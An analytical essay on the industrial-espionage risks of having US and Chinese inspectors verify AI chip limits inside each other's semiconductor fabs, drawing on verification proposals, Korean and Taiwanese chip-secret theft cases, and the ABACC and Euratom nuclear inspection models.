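# Espionage risk when US and Chinese inspectors enter each other's chip fabs

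## What would foreign inspectors do in a chip fab?

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on silicon wafers. Researchers who want the United States and China to limit the chips used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed sending inspectors into fabs to confirm that both countries keep to the limits. A Chinese national might inspect a fab in Arizona, where Intel and the Taiwanese company TSMC both run plants, while an American inspected one in Shanghai run by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Each inspector would check the host government's declaration of the fab's equipment and past output against the machines, wafers and records on site. Anyone who could do this well could also recognise much of what makes the fab valuable, so the inspections themselves create a risk of industrial espionage, the covert or unauthorised taking of commercially valuable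 technical information.

The US and China have no regime for inspecting each other's fabs, so the nearest working models come from nuclear energy. The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), founded in 1991, checks that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons. Each country's nationals inspect the other's plants. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) runs a comparable system of accounting and inspection across the European Union. Its inspectors work for the European Commission, an institution the member states share.

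### How a fab turns wafers into chips

A fab builds circuits one layer at a time on blank wafers, which are polished silicon discs, 300 millimetres across in a modern plant. Machines lay a thin film over the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. A lithography scanner then projects that layer's pattern from a mask (a plate carrying the master copy) onto the resist, one section of the wafer at a time. Developer fluid washes away part of the resist, and etching machines cut into the film where the resist is gone. Depending on the layer, other machines then implant atoms to change how the silicon conducts, or fill the cuts with metal. After cleaning and measurement, the wafer goes through the cycle again. A leading-edge chip, one from the most advanced processes in production, takes dozens of these cycles and many hundreds of steps, and a wafer can spend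 around three months in the fab. The settings and order of the steps make up the process recipe.

The scanner largely determines how fine the pattern can be. Older scanners use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. The newest, all made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose much shorter wavelength prints finer lines in one exposure. A DUV scanner can still produce very fine patterns if the fab exposes the same layer several times with different masks, but this takes longer and usually yields fewer working chips. Chinese fabs, which can't buy EUV scanners because of export controls, have made fairly advanced chips this way.

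After the last layer, technicians test the wafer, cut it into individual dies and package them, often in another building or another country. An AI processor gets its high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside it, only during packaging, so an inspector who never leaves the fab does not see a complete AI chip.

### What an inspector would check

A declaration about chip production could contain four things worth verifying:

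- The number and identity of the lithography scanners. The inspector counts them, reads model and serial numbers, and looks for machines that the host left out. The manufacturer's sales records would be a useful cross-check.
- The number of wafers processed. Production logs give this directly, and purchases of blank wafers or the scanners' own counters can show whether the logs are honest.
- The type of chip. This means looking at masks, at wafers partway through production or at finished dies, and comparing them with a declared design.
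- The destination of the output. Serial numbers and shipping records should let an inspector follow a batch from the fab to the packaging plant and on to a declared data centre.

Inspectors can count scanners to set a loose upper limit on a fab's output. For illustration, if a scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time, it handles 150 × 24 × 30 × 0.8 = 86,400 wafer passes in a 30-day month. If every wafer needs 20 passes through that kind of scanner, one machine supports 4,320 finished wafers a month. At roughly 60 of the largest AI dies per wafer, that is about 260,000 dies before defects. With 15 passes per wafer, the same machine supports 5,760 wafers, and with 25, only 3,456. To set a tight limit, inspectors need to know the number of passes, which is part of the process recipe and something the fab would rather keep secret.

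Chip type is probably harder to verify. The same production line can make phone processors one week and AI processors the next, and the two are easiest to tell apart once packaging has added the memory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that experts can infer a chip's performance from its design or by taking apart a finished sample. They could do this outside the fab, which would make inspections less intrusive, but it would only cover the designs and samples they receive. Detecting a concealed production run would still require wafer counts, cameras or people on the floor.

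### What the proposals say about fabs and about spying

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the idea, lists fab inspections among ten ways to detect violations. Under its proposal, inspectors would look for EUV machines, which show what kinds of chip a site can make, and use the site's floor area or number of scanners to bound estimates of its output. They would also sample chips, possibly midway through production, to check for any control mechanisms that an agreement required. Inspectors or instruments could also stay on site to monitor the fab continuously. Looking for EUV machines would be less informative in Shanghai than in Arizona, because a fab without them could still make chips that matter to an agreement by using repeated DUV exposures.

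Wasil and colleagues discuss espionage only briefly. They say that inspectors may receive limited access to preserve privacy or trade secrets, and give the example of an inspector who can rule out a forbidden AI training run but cannot see exactly what the computers are doing. That example concerns data centres and AI developers. They do not work out how to limit access in a fab, where the machine inspectors need to check may also be the one the fab needs to hide. They also leave the design of the inspecting agency to future research.

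Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a broader role for fab inspectors. Inspectors would confirm that a plant builds the agreed mechanisms into its chips, has the manufacturing capacity it claims, and does no unauthorised production or distribution. They would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. Scher and Thiergart argue that new chips are comparatively easy to track because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones. They also raise the possibility that each side would evaluate the other's chip designs and test its finished chips for hidden flaws.

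Scher and Thiergart rate a mechanism's feasibility as "high" when no major technological hurdle is known, so a mechanism can earn that rating while the politics of admitting a rival's engineers remain unsolved. Their time estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide. They call these assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the ratings. They plan for an adversary state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. For data centres, they discuss methods that would protect secrets by reporting only whether a declared computation was genuine, but their entry on fab inspections includes no equivalent.

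The proposal that most directly puts Washington and Beijing in charge comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a coalition led by the two countries that would prohibit AI training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, locate existing AI chips, track newly produced ones and keep any large group of them in monitored facilities. The plan also supports independent checking by the United States and China, so neither would have to rely wholly on a common agency. Scher and colleagues list two drawbacks, that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would lose its lead in AI, and accept both because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. Someone who shares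 their estimate of the danger may well agree, but a government that doubts it would want to know how much information could leak.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes that monitors follow every new AI chip in scope from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. As a penalty for refusal, production would stop at any fab they could not track. The scheme depends on the supply chain having very few firms. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. The scheme gets weaker if the agreement tries to catch smaller quantities of computing power, because a small secret fab then becomes practical. For that case, the paper suggests tracking the manufacturing equipment too. Even if production stopped, inspectors would still have to confirm that a supposedly idle fab was idle, or that a working one made only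 permitted chips.

### Three different espionage risks

Arms control negotiators faced this problem long before AI. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* notes that these inspections would have created opportunities for espionage as well as assurance, and that the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which required intrusive inspections to verify. In fabs, espionage covers at least three separate dangers. What follows is inference, since no such inspectorate has operated in a US or Chinese fab.

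The obvious danger is that an inspector collects secrets for an intelligence service, which might give a Chinese inspector a list of questions before a trip to Arizona or debrief an American inspector after a visit to Shanghai. Secrets could also leak unintentionally, because an experienced process engineer remembers what he or she sees, even if phones are confiscated, and may later take a job with a competitor at home.

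The host might also recruit the inspector through money, blackmail or persuasion. A recruited inspector could approve a false declaration or warn the host which site would receive the next surprise visit. The host could also learn the sending country's secrets from its inspectors. Someone competent to judge a leading-edge fab has probably worked in one, so an American inspector would bring knowledge of American chipmaking within reach of Chinese intelligence officers on every visit to Shanghai. Counterintelligence, the work of detecting and blocking foreign spying and recruitment, would therefore have to cover inspectors abroad as well as the plants at home.

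The last danger is a false accusation. A host hiding undeclared production could accuse an inspector of spying to end the visit at a convenient moment. The other government would struggle to tell whether the charge was true, because honest inspection can look like spying. An inspector who asks how many times each wafer passes through the scanner, for example, may be checking capacity or copying a recipe. The host also controls most of the evidence, including the plant's cameras and access logs. If the agreement halted production at untracked fabs, a host that made a false accusation would lose output, but so would one that had caught a real spy, unless a replacement inspector arrived quickly.

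### Where US–China talks stand in December 2026

The two governments are discussing AI, but their public agenda includes nothing close to fab inspections. The current talks date from the May 2026 Beijing summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington had issued no parallel statement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that by late September both governments had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November.

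Before the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue's work as the two governments sharing methods for testing AI models and alerting each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both tasks rely on what each government chooses to tell the other, and neither gives anyone a right to enter a building.

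Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance. Chips remained a source of conflict. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the meeting followed new US restrictions on advanced AI chips and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. It also reported that the presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

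Neither government appears to have publicly proposed inspecting the other's fabs. VOA reported that Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so an American proposal looks unlikely for now. Verification is getting more attention outside government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, considers how the two countries could turn AI commitments into claims that each can check. According to the paper, practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will need further research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.

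## What could an inspector learn inside a fab?

The damage a spying inspector could do depends on which secrets they could reach. Some are visible on a walk through the fab. Others are in its records, or could be learned by analyzing a sample or talking with an engineer. These secrets vary widely in what a competitor would gain from them and how quickly they go out of date.

Nobody has measured what inspectors learn inside a fab, so any estimate of what that knowledge is worth or how long it stays useful is partly a guess. The best check is court cases in which people took chip secrets, or allegedly did. The people in these cases were all employees or suppliers, who had passwords, months or years of access, and colleagues who trusted them. An inspector would probably have an escort and a few days. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often inspectors would steal or how much they would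 take, but better evidence of which secrets a rival wants badly enough to pay for.

### What is visible on a walk

In a modern cleanroom, the machines stand in long rows, and most have the maker's name on the front. An inspector who knew the equipment could count the fab's scanners, etchers and deposition tools (which lay down thin films) and note who made them. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of wafers between the machines. The inspector could also see where these boxes pile up, which would suggest what is holding back production.

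A competitor would probably gain little from most of this, because equipment makers sell to several rival fabs and already have a fair idea of what each one runs. The information would stay accurate for years, though, since fabs rarely remove working machines that cost tens of millions of dollars.

An inspector who knows both a fab's scanner count and its output can run the usual capacity calculation backwards to estimate how many scanner passes each wafer makes. Suppose a fab has 12 scanners that can each handle 86,400 wafer passes a month, and it declares 40,000 finished wafers a month. The average wafer then makes 12 × 86,400 / 40,000 ≈ 26 passes. This assumes that the fab is working at capacity and that the scanners run 80% of the time; at 70% the answer is 23 passes, and at 90% it is 29. The estimate is rough, but it gives a fair idea of how heavily the fab relies on repeated exposures,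 which is part of the process recipe. The calculation needs only the scanner count and the wafer count, both of which it is the inspector's job to verify, so keeping the inspector away from the machines' controls would not stop this leak.

A building's design can also be a secret. In June 2023, South Korean prosecutors announced charges against Choi Jinseog, a former Samsung executive, over an alleged plan to copy one of the company's chip plants in the Chinese city of Xi'an. According to Asia Business Daily's *Trial of Former Samsung Executive Accused of Leaking Trade Secrets to China*, he allegedly took blueprints and data on the cleanroom conditions that strongly affect yield, the share of chips that work. Silicon UK's *South Korea Claims Former Samsung Employee Stole Chip Secrets*, citing Reuters, reported that the secrets allegedly came through Samsung's suppliers and would have helped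 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn set up the plant. Prosecutors put Samsung's loss at more than $200 million.

Choi denies the charges. His trial opened in July 2023 (Free Malaysia Today, *Trial starts for Korean accused of selling Samsung’s secrets to China*, 2023) and was still running in September 2025. No verdict appears to have been reported since.

Even a fab's water supply can involve valuable secrets. An employee of Samsung Engineering printed or emailed himself design templates, control algorithms and equipment specifications for a system that makes ultra-pure water, then joined a Chinese semiconductor consultancy. Lower courts sentenced him to three years in prison for leaking trade secrets and breach of trust, but acquitted him under South Korea's law on industrial technology. In May 2026 the country's Supreme Court overturned the acquittal and sent the case back. According to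 Financial News' *Supreme Court Says Semiconductor 'Ultra-Pure Water Technology' Also Qualifies as a National* (2026), the court reasoned that designs for such systems can qualify as advanced technology.

The valuable material in both cases was in documents. Someone walking past a water plant can see the tanks but not the control algorithms, and someone standing in a cleanroom can't see the vibration and air-purity limits its designers worked to. An ordinary walk through a fab would therefore reveal much less than Choi allegedly took.

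However, inspectors looking for a hidden production line would want more than a tour. Floor plans could show a room the host had left out, and water and power use could show whether a supposedly idle fab was running. Requests for this information would be reasonable, but they would bring inspectors fairly close to the kinds of documents at issue in the Korean cases.

### What the records hold

The process recipe is probably the most damaging single thing an inspector could learn. The best-documented theft of one involves CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, the chips used in high-bandwidth memory. In September 2016, a Samsung engineer surnamed Park allegedly copied the specifications for the company's 18-nanometre DRAM process by hand onto 12 pages and smuggled them out, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*.

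The notes allegedly covered more than 600 steps and included gas-flow ratios and photoresist settings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Samsung engineer accused of giving 10nm DRAM data to China's CXMT*. TechSpot explains that engineers call the source document a Process Recipe Plan, which lists the temperatures and pressures for each step. A competitor with one can skip many failed experiments.

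UDN's *向大陸企業洩露半導體技術 三星電子前員工被判7年*, a Taiwanese report on the first verdict against one of the engineers, gives Korean prosecutors' estimate of the damage. They say Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) on the technology, and allege that the leak cost it 5 trillion won (about $3.8 billion) in sales in 2024 alone. The sales figure is uncertain because it comes from the prosecution and depends on how CXMT would have done without the notes, which nobody can observe. But even if it is ten times too high, the 12 pages of handwritten notes would have cost Samsung around $380 million in sales that year.

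Two of the former Samsung employees who went to CXMT have received prison sentences. Jeon, who oversaw equipment investment there, got seven years, which the Seoul High Court cut to five in October 2026. Kim, who headed the first phase of development, got six years and four months and a fine of 200 million won in April 2026, after the Supreme Court ordered a retrial. He could still appeal at that point, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*. Interpol has issued a notice seeking Park, and other former Samsung employees are still on trial.

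The dates suggest that a recipe can stay useful for a long time. How long seems to depend mainly on how far behind the recipient is. Leading chipmakers introduce a new process every two or three years, so a competitor at the same level would soon lose interest in an old recipe. But CXMT was a new company in 2016 and far behind. The prosecutors date its mass production of this class of DRAM to 2023, and they were still counting Samsung's losses in 2024.

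A fab's yield on a new process can improve from month to month, so last year's figure is probably mostly out of date. A competitor could use a current figure to estimate what each working chip costs to make, and customers could use it to judge how hard they could bargain.

Inspectors who traced a fab's output would struggle not to learn its yield. Suppose the fab finishes 10,000 wafers with 60 large AI dies on each, which makes 600,000 dies, and 270,000 of them go on to packaging as working chips. The yield is 45%. A simple model of random defects then gives the defect density, the number engineers use to compare fabs that make chips of different sizes:

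Y = e<sup>−AD</sup>, so D = −ln(Y) / A

Here Y is the yield, A is the die area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit area. For a die of 8 square centimetres, a yield of 45% implies about 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Companies often sell partly defective dies with the bad sections switched off, in which case the true density would be higher. Even so, an inspector could get a fairly good estimate from two totals without seeing a yield report.

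A rival chip designer could learn from a fab's order book how many processors a competitor has ordered and roughly when the competitor plans to launch them. This information goes out of date within a few quarters. A leak would harm the fab's customer, which might have had no say in admitting the inspectors.

### What samples give away

Once a chip is on sale, a sample from the fab would give an inspector little information that competitors can't already get. Anyone can buy a phone, remove the processor and examine it under an electron microscope, and specialist firms do this commercially. One of them, the Canadian company TechInsights, concluded in 2023 that SMIC had made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei. A sample taken earlier could reveal an unreleased design, but most of that design would stop being secret once the chip went on sale.

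An unfinished wafer would be much more useful to a competitor than a finished chip. Many steps in a recipe lay down material that a later step removes, and the finished chip may show little trace of it. A wafer taken from the middle of production still has those layers, and a laboratory could measure their thickness and the shape of the cuts. The measurements could expose parts of the recipe that no one can recover from a chip bought in a shop, and would stay useful for as long as the recipient's own process lagged behind. An inspector could plausibly request such a wafer, since Wasil and colleagues proposed sampling of this kind.

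Masks are sensitive too. Software distorts the pattern on a mask to offset the way light blurs at this scale, so the pattern is not simply an enlarged copy of the circuit. ASML sued XTAL, a Silicon Valley start-up whose founders included former employees of ASML's software subsidiary Brion, for stealing trade secrets in this kind of software. A California jury found for ASML in November 2018, and the court entered a judgment of $845 million in 2019, by which time XTAL had filed for bankruptcy. ASML rejected press claims that the theft was part of a Chinese national conspiracy.

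An inspector who examined a mask would see the output of such software but not its source code. A skilled team might infer some of the correction rules from enough masks, but this would be slow and much less useful than having the code. The more immediate risk is to the customer, whose circuit design is on the mask.

### What staff could explain

The TSMC case shows how useful a well-informed question can be. The leak went to the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker that supplies TSMC. Prosecutors said that Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, repeatedly asked two engineers still at the company for secret technical information between late 2023 and early 2025, according to UDN's *台積電洩密案 東京威力公司不上訴確定*, a report on the unit's decision not to appeal. Photographs of the material would help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines and qualify them for TSMC's 2-nanometre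 production line.

A Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in April 2026. The two engineers who supplied him got three and two years, another TSMC engineer got six, and a Tokyo Electron employee got a suspended ten-month sentence, according to Focus Taiwan (2026) and UDN. The ten-year and six-year terms became final on 30 July, when the Supreme Court rejected the two men's appeals (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). Tokyo Electron's unit admitted the offence and received a fine of NT$150 million, suspended on condition that it pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the state.

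Tokyo Electron already made etching machines and wanted to know how to make them perform better at particular steps in TSMC's process, so it didn't need a whole recipe. A company that is close to a working process may need only a few answers, which an inspector could remember. Copying all 600 steps of a DRAM recipe from memory would take a very large number of visits, but an inspector might need only one conversation to learn a setting that a team at home has failed to find for six months.

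An inspector would also have good reasons to start such conversations, and Scher and Thiergart's proposal includes employee interviews. The most useful answers might be about failures, such as a chemical the fab tried and abandoned or a machine that drifts out of adjustment after a week. A finished chip contains no sign of these failures, and knowing about them would save a competitor from repeating them. This knowledge probably stays useful for longer than information about yields or order volumes.

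A foreign government could also learn from interviews whom to recruit. According to UDN's account of the CXMT investigation, a former Samsung department head hired key specialists for each core process. A defendant named Jeon received about 2.9 billion won ($2.2 million) from CXMT over six years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Jeon also testified that CXMT's chief executive at the time had ordered Korean staff to bring him Samsung's recipes and threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused. Jeon had an incentive to say this, because the court counted Jeon's testimony in a related case as grounds for leniency. Still, if the account is roughly right, the names of a few unhappy engineers might be more useful to a foreign government than anything an inspector could sketch.

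These cases may understate the harm that looking and listening can do. The evidence in all of them includes documents, photographs or code, which leave traces that prosecutors can use. Memories don't leave such traces, so people may often carry secrets to a new employer in their heads without facing charges.

Proving a theft can also require revealing the secret. Asia Business Daily reported that in a second case against Choi, the Seoul court examined a witness behind closed doors to protect Samsung's technology. A fab that accused an inspector would be in a worse position, because the inspector's government would want to see the evidence.

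### Would the information be enough to make chips?

Even if all of this is true, inspections might not help a competitor much, because chipmaking relies heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up through practice and can't fully write down. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, applies this argument to EUV scanners in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US congressional commission. He says that building a scanner is difficult even with stolen designs, and that keeping it running takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. If he is right, an inspector who saw a scanner for an afternoon, or even left with drawings of it, would have only a small part of what a competitor needs.

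Chipmakers' experience supports him. Intel has long built fabs under a policy called Copy Exactly, in which engineers reproduce a working plant down to details with no proven effect on the chips, because they can't be sure which details matter. TSMC already had the recipes for its first Arizona fab, but it delayed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent experienced people from Taiwan. If TSMC found it hard to transfer a process to its own new fab, a foreign inspector would presumably find it much harder to transfer one to SMIC.

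CXMT's history is also consistent with the argument. The company allegedly had Samsung's recipe in 2016, along with people who had worked with it. The prosecutors say it also obtained information about SK Hynix's process through suppliers, and that mass production followed only in 2023. That may overstate the delay, since in 2020 CXMT was already selling memory that it described as 19-nanometre. But even three or four years is a long time for a company that already had the recipe.

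Its recruits also had to share information with one another. In February 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court ruled that each exchange of trade secrets between accomplices is a separate crime (Financial News, *Is Stealing Technology the End of It?*, 2026). The recruits' need to share is consistent with no single person knowing enough to run the process.

The second case against Choi suggests how much time a competitor might save. It involves Chengdu Gaozhen, a chip company he set up in 2020 with 400 billion won from a Chinese local government. Prosecutors say the company used stolen Samsung technology to cut development from four to five years to 18 months. It also hired many Korean specialists, so the allegation doesn't show how much time the documents would have saved on their own. An inspector would bring home less information than the documents contained and wouldn't bring any specialists.

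China's effort to build its own EUV scanner is a harder test for Lohn's argument. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype early that year, using some parts from older ASML machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and no independent engineer appears to have publicly examined the machine.

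If the report is accurate, Lohn is right that people matter more than drawings. China seems to have needed ASML's former engineers to get this far, and even with them it was years from a usable machine. But the report also shows the limit of his argument, because people take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs. Tacit knowledge therefore protects a company much better against stolen blueprints than against recruitment.

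An inspector would be more like someone with blueprints than a former ASML engineer, because watching others run a machine for a few days a year doesn't teach what a decade of repairing it does. The main risk is that an inspector could report to people at home who already have hands-on experience and are stuck on particular problems. China has many such people, especially at SMIC.

The protection may also be getting weaker. Lohn points out that companies are now writing down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it, which also makes that knowledge easier to steal. For example, a fab might keep detailed notes on every scanner repair to train an AI assistant. If an inspector then asked for the maintenance log to check how much the scanner had run, the log would also contain some of the fab's practical knowledge.

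Even so, inspections may not be China's best route to American or Taiwanese technology. According to Lohn, the Chinese government already hacks companies and recruits their experts. TechSpot reports that Jeon had spent almost three decades at Samsung before joining CXMT, and no inspector could match that experience. The risk should therefore be judged by how much inspections would add to existing losses. They would probably add a modest amount for a whole process and more for specific problems that hackers and recruits have failed to solve.

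### The two countries would learn different things

No published study appears to compare what Chinese and American inspectors would gain from each other's fabs, so the comparison has to be inference.

A Chinese inspector in Arizona could learn mainly about manufacturing methods. China's fabs are behind, so the information would stay useful for years. Some of it couldn't be used immediately, such as EUV exposure settings, which are of little use to a fab without an EUV scanner. Knowledge of etching, deposition, cleaning and defect control would be easier to apply, because Chinese fabs already do all of these with their existing equipment.

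Some of the secrets in Arizona also belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company. UDN reported that the material on Tokyo Electron's hard drive included technology for chips of 14 nanometres and below, which Taiwan treats as a core national technology. Taiwan would therefore suffer part of the harm from any leak at TSMC's American plants, even if only the United States and China had signed the agreement.

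An American inspector in Shanghai would find less that American chipmakers want to copy, although SMIC's experience making fine patterns without EUV might interest some of them. The US government would learn much more than the chipmakers. SMIC's yields would show how costly it is to make advanced chips under export controls, and so how well the controls are working. The number of Chinese-made etchers and deposition tools on the production line would show which foreign machines SMIC can now do without. If the fab still relied on imports for one kind of tool, the government would know what to restrict next.

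The equipment's origin might be the most sensitive thing an inspector could learn. The serial numbers and sales records that inspectors use to check the declared scanners could also show that a machine was first sold to a different buyer and reached SMIC through an intermediary. American officials could then act against the intermediary or press the manufacturer to stop servicing the machine. This information would stay useful for as long as the supply route was open. It would also be hard to get in other ways. The US agency that enforces controls on chipmaking equipment also tracks illegal shipments of AI chips, and Lohn says it is underfunded.

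The two hosts would therefore worry about different behaviour. A Chinese inspector who did only the assigned work in Arizona would learn scanner counts, rough yields and the approximate number of passes, but would have to go beyond the job to learn most of what makes the process work. An American inspector could follow every rule in Shanghai and still bring home serial numbers that lead to new sanctions. Choosing inspectors carefully might reduce the risk in Arizona but would do little for SMIC, because even an honest inspector's official report could do the damage there.

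## How do ABACC and Euratom choose inspectors?

ABACC and Euratom both send foreign inspectors into nuclear plants that hold industrial secrets, but they differ in how they keep those inspectors honest. ABACC relies mainly on nationality and lets its inspectors keep their jobs at home, while Euratom relies mainly on the inspectors' employment by the European Commission, which can send them to any member state. In both systems, the rules protecting industrial secrets must still let inspectors search for diverted nuclear material.

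### How an Argentine engineer comes to inspect a Brazilian plant

Before an engineer at an Argentine fuel plant can inspect in Brazil, Argentina nominates her and ABACC's governing body, the Commission, appoints her, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024*. The Commission has two members from each country, so neither can outvote the other, and Brazil's members can presumably block an Argentine they don't want in Brazilian plants.

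She then needs training. ABACC's *Our Work* lists a general course with lectures and laboratory demonstrations of the equipment, followed by specialised courses on surveillance systems, accounting audits and fuel plants. One workshop uses field exercises to teach ABACC and IAEA inspectors the procedures for Brazil's uranium enrichment facilities, which are probably the most sensitive places an Argentine inspector will enter. In 2024, ABACC trained 51 inspectors in four courses and two workshops. In November 2026, it reported that ten new Argentine inspectors had taken the general course in Buenos Aires the previous month.

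After the course she goes back to her job at the fuel plant until ABACC's Secretariat calls her for a mission. The Secretariat runs the agency from day to day and has six Argentine and six Brazilian members. Its two most senior officers, the Secretary and Deputy Secretary, swap roles every year. The Secretariat chooses inspectors for each mission from the Commission's approved list, so a Brazilian plant manager can't choose a friendly Argentine inspector.

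ABACC divides a mission into three stages. The engineer first goes to ABACC, where staff brief her on the plant and give her measuring equipment and metal seals. A seal on a container or door shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit. At the plant, the operator accompanies her throughout. Afterwards she writes a report, enters her data in the inspection database, and returns the equipment, every unused seal and any old seals she has removed.

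These rules offer some protection against spying, though ABACC doesn't describe them that way. Because the agency supplies the instruments, an inspector has less reason to bring her own. Her escort works for the company whose secrets are at risk and knows which equipment is sensitive, which an escort from a ministry might not.

Much of an inspector's work at an enrichment plant has little to do with how the machines work. In 2024, ABACC's inspectors made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments, collected 49 samples of nuclear material and 56 environmental samples to test for traces of uranium, and carried out 95 audits of accounting records. An inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium, measure how enriched it is and compare both figures with the plant's books without learning how the plant enriched it.

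Visits to verify design information are more revealing. Inspectors check that the plant's layout and equipment match what the operator declared, so that nobody can divert material through an undeclared pipe or use a room missing from the plans. ABACC made 61 of these visits in 2024, on top of its ordinary inspections. Inspectors have to study the plant itself, and those who work in the same industry will understand more of it than the check requires.

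### Inspectors for about two weeks a year

Most of ABACC's inspectors do little inspecting. In 2024, the year with the fullest breakdown, Brazil and Argentina had 100 designated inspectors between them, and the Secretariat called in 55.

| 2024 | Brazilians inspecting Argentina | Argentines inspecting Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Designated inspectors | 53 | 47 |
| Inspectors called in | 27 | 28 |
| Inspections | 52 | 60 |
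| Unannounced inspections (included above) | 2 | 15 |
| Design verification visits | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days, including design visits | 156 | 387 |

The total is 112 inspections and 543 inspector-days. If the people called in did all of this work, each Argentine inspected for an average of 387 / 28 ≈ 14 days and each Brazilian for 156 / 27 ≈ 6 days. ABACC separately counts 1,222 inspector-days of "availability", which presumably includes travel, briefings and waiting. Even that averages only about 22 days per person a year.

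The Argentine figure was probably higher than in a normal year because of work at Brazil's Angra 2 nuclear power plant. ABACC's inspectors were there almost continuously between April and September 2024 to watch used fuel being moved into dry storage. The annual report puts the resulting rise in inspection effort at nearly 40% in one passage and 60% in another, so the size of the increase is uncertain. For 2025, ABACC reports 119 inspections, 98 inspectors and 75 facilities.

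All of these inspectors work in the nuclear industry of their own country. ABACC says this makes them more effective, which is plausible. Someone who handles fuel for a living should notice a misplaced container or a nonsensical measurement that a generalist might miss. It's also cheap, since ABACC doesn't have to pay 100 full-time salaries for a few hundred days of work.

This arrangement is close to the worst available for protecting secrets, though. The engineer may inspect a Brazilian plant on Thursday and be back at her desk in Argentina on Monday, among colleagues who work on similar problems. She could leak a secret without doing anything as deliberate as copying a drawing. If a colleague asks why a valve keeps failing, she might describe how the Brazilians arranged theirs, and she may not realise that this is a leak.

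The part-time system also gives a foreign intelligence service about 100 possible recruits, most of whom spend nearly the whole year outside ABACC's supervision. They wouldn't be hard to find, because ABACC appears to publish a list of inspectors for each country on its website.

### Why send each country's inspectors to the other?

ABACC's one stated reason for having each country's inspectors check the other's plants is to keep the results impartial. A Brazilian inspecting a Brazilian plant might have trained with the manager or hope to work there one day, and the same ministry might pay them both. If she found uranium missing, reporting it would bring trouble on her own country and perhaps on her career.

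An Argentine inspector who found uranium missing at a Brazilian plant would be warning her country about a possible nuclear weapons programme next door, and people at home would probably thank her. To hide the loss, the Brazilian operator would have to persuade her to conceal a threat to Argentina, then do the same with each later inspector, whom it can't choose. Assigning inspectors to the other country therefore makes collusion harder, because the inspector wants to find violations and the host would need to corrupt several people with that motive.

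If having Argentines and Brazilians inspect each other's plants works because inspectors favour their own country, we can't also assume they will be neutral about the host's technology. The loyalty that leads an Argentine inspector to report missing uranium at a Brazilian plant also gives her a reason to report a clever piece of equipment there. A Brazilian inspector could steal the plant's designs and sell them abroad, but she would be harming her own country. The Argentine has an industry at home that might want the designs, and she may even work for it.

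How much this matters depends on what the plants contain. At the end of 2024, ABACC's 75 facilities included 38 laboratories, stores and other small sites, 13 research reactors and similar units, 11 plants that convert uranium or make fuel, and 8 power reactors. The other 5 were enrichment facilities, 3 in Brazil and 2 in Argentina. Many of the non-enrichment sites probably hold little that a neighbour would try hard to steal. The risk is more serious at enrichment plants, and Brazil also limited what inspectors could see of its centrifuges at Resende.

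Reciprocity gives both countries some protection. If an Argentine inspector stole a Brazilian design, Brazil could tell its own inspectors to do the same in Argentina, or stop admitting Argentina's inspectors. This threat works best when both sides have roughly as much to lose, because a country with little worth stealing would have less reason to fear theft in return.

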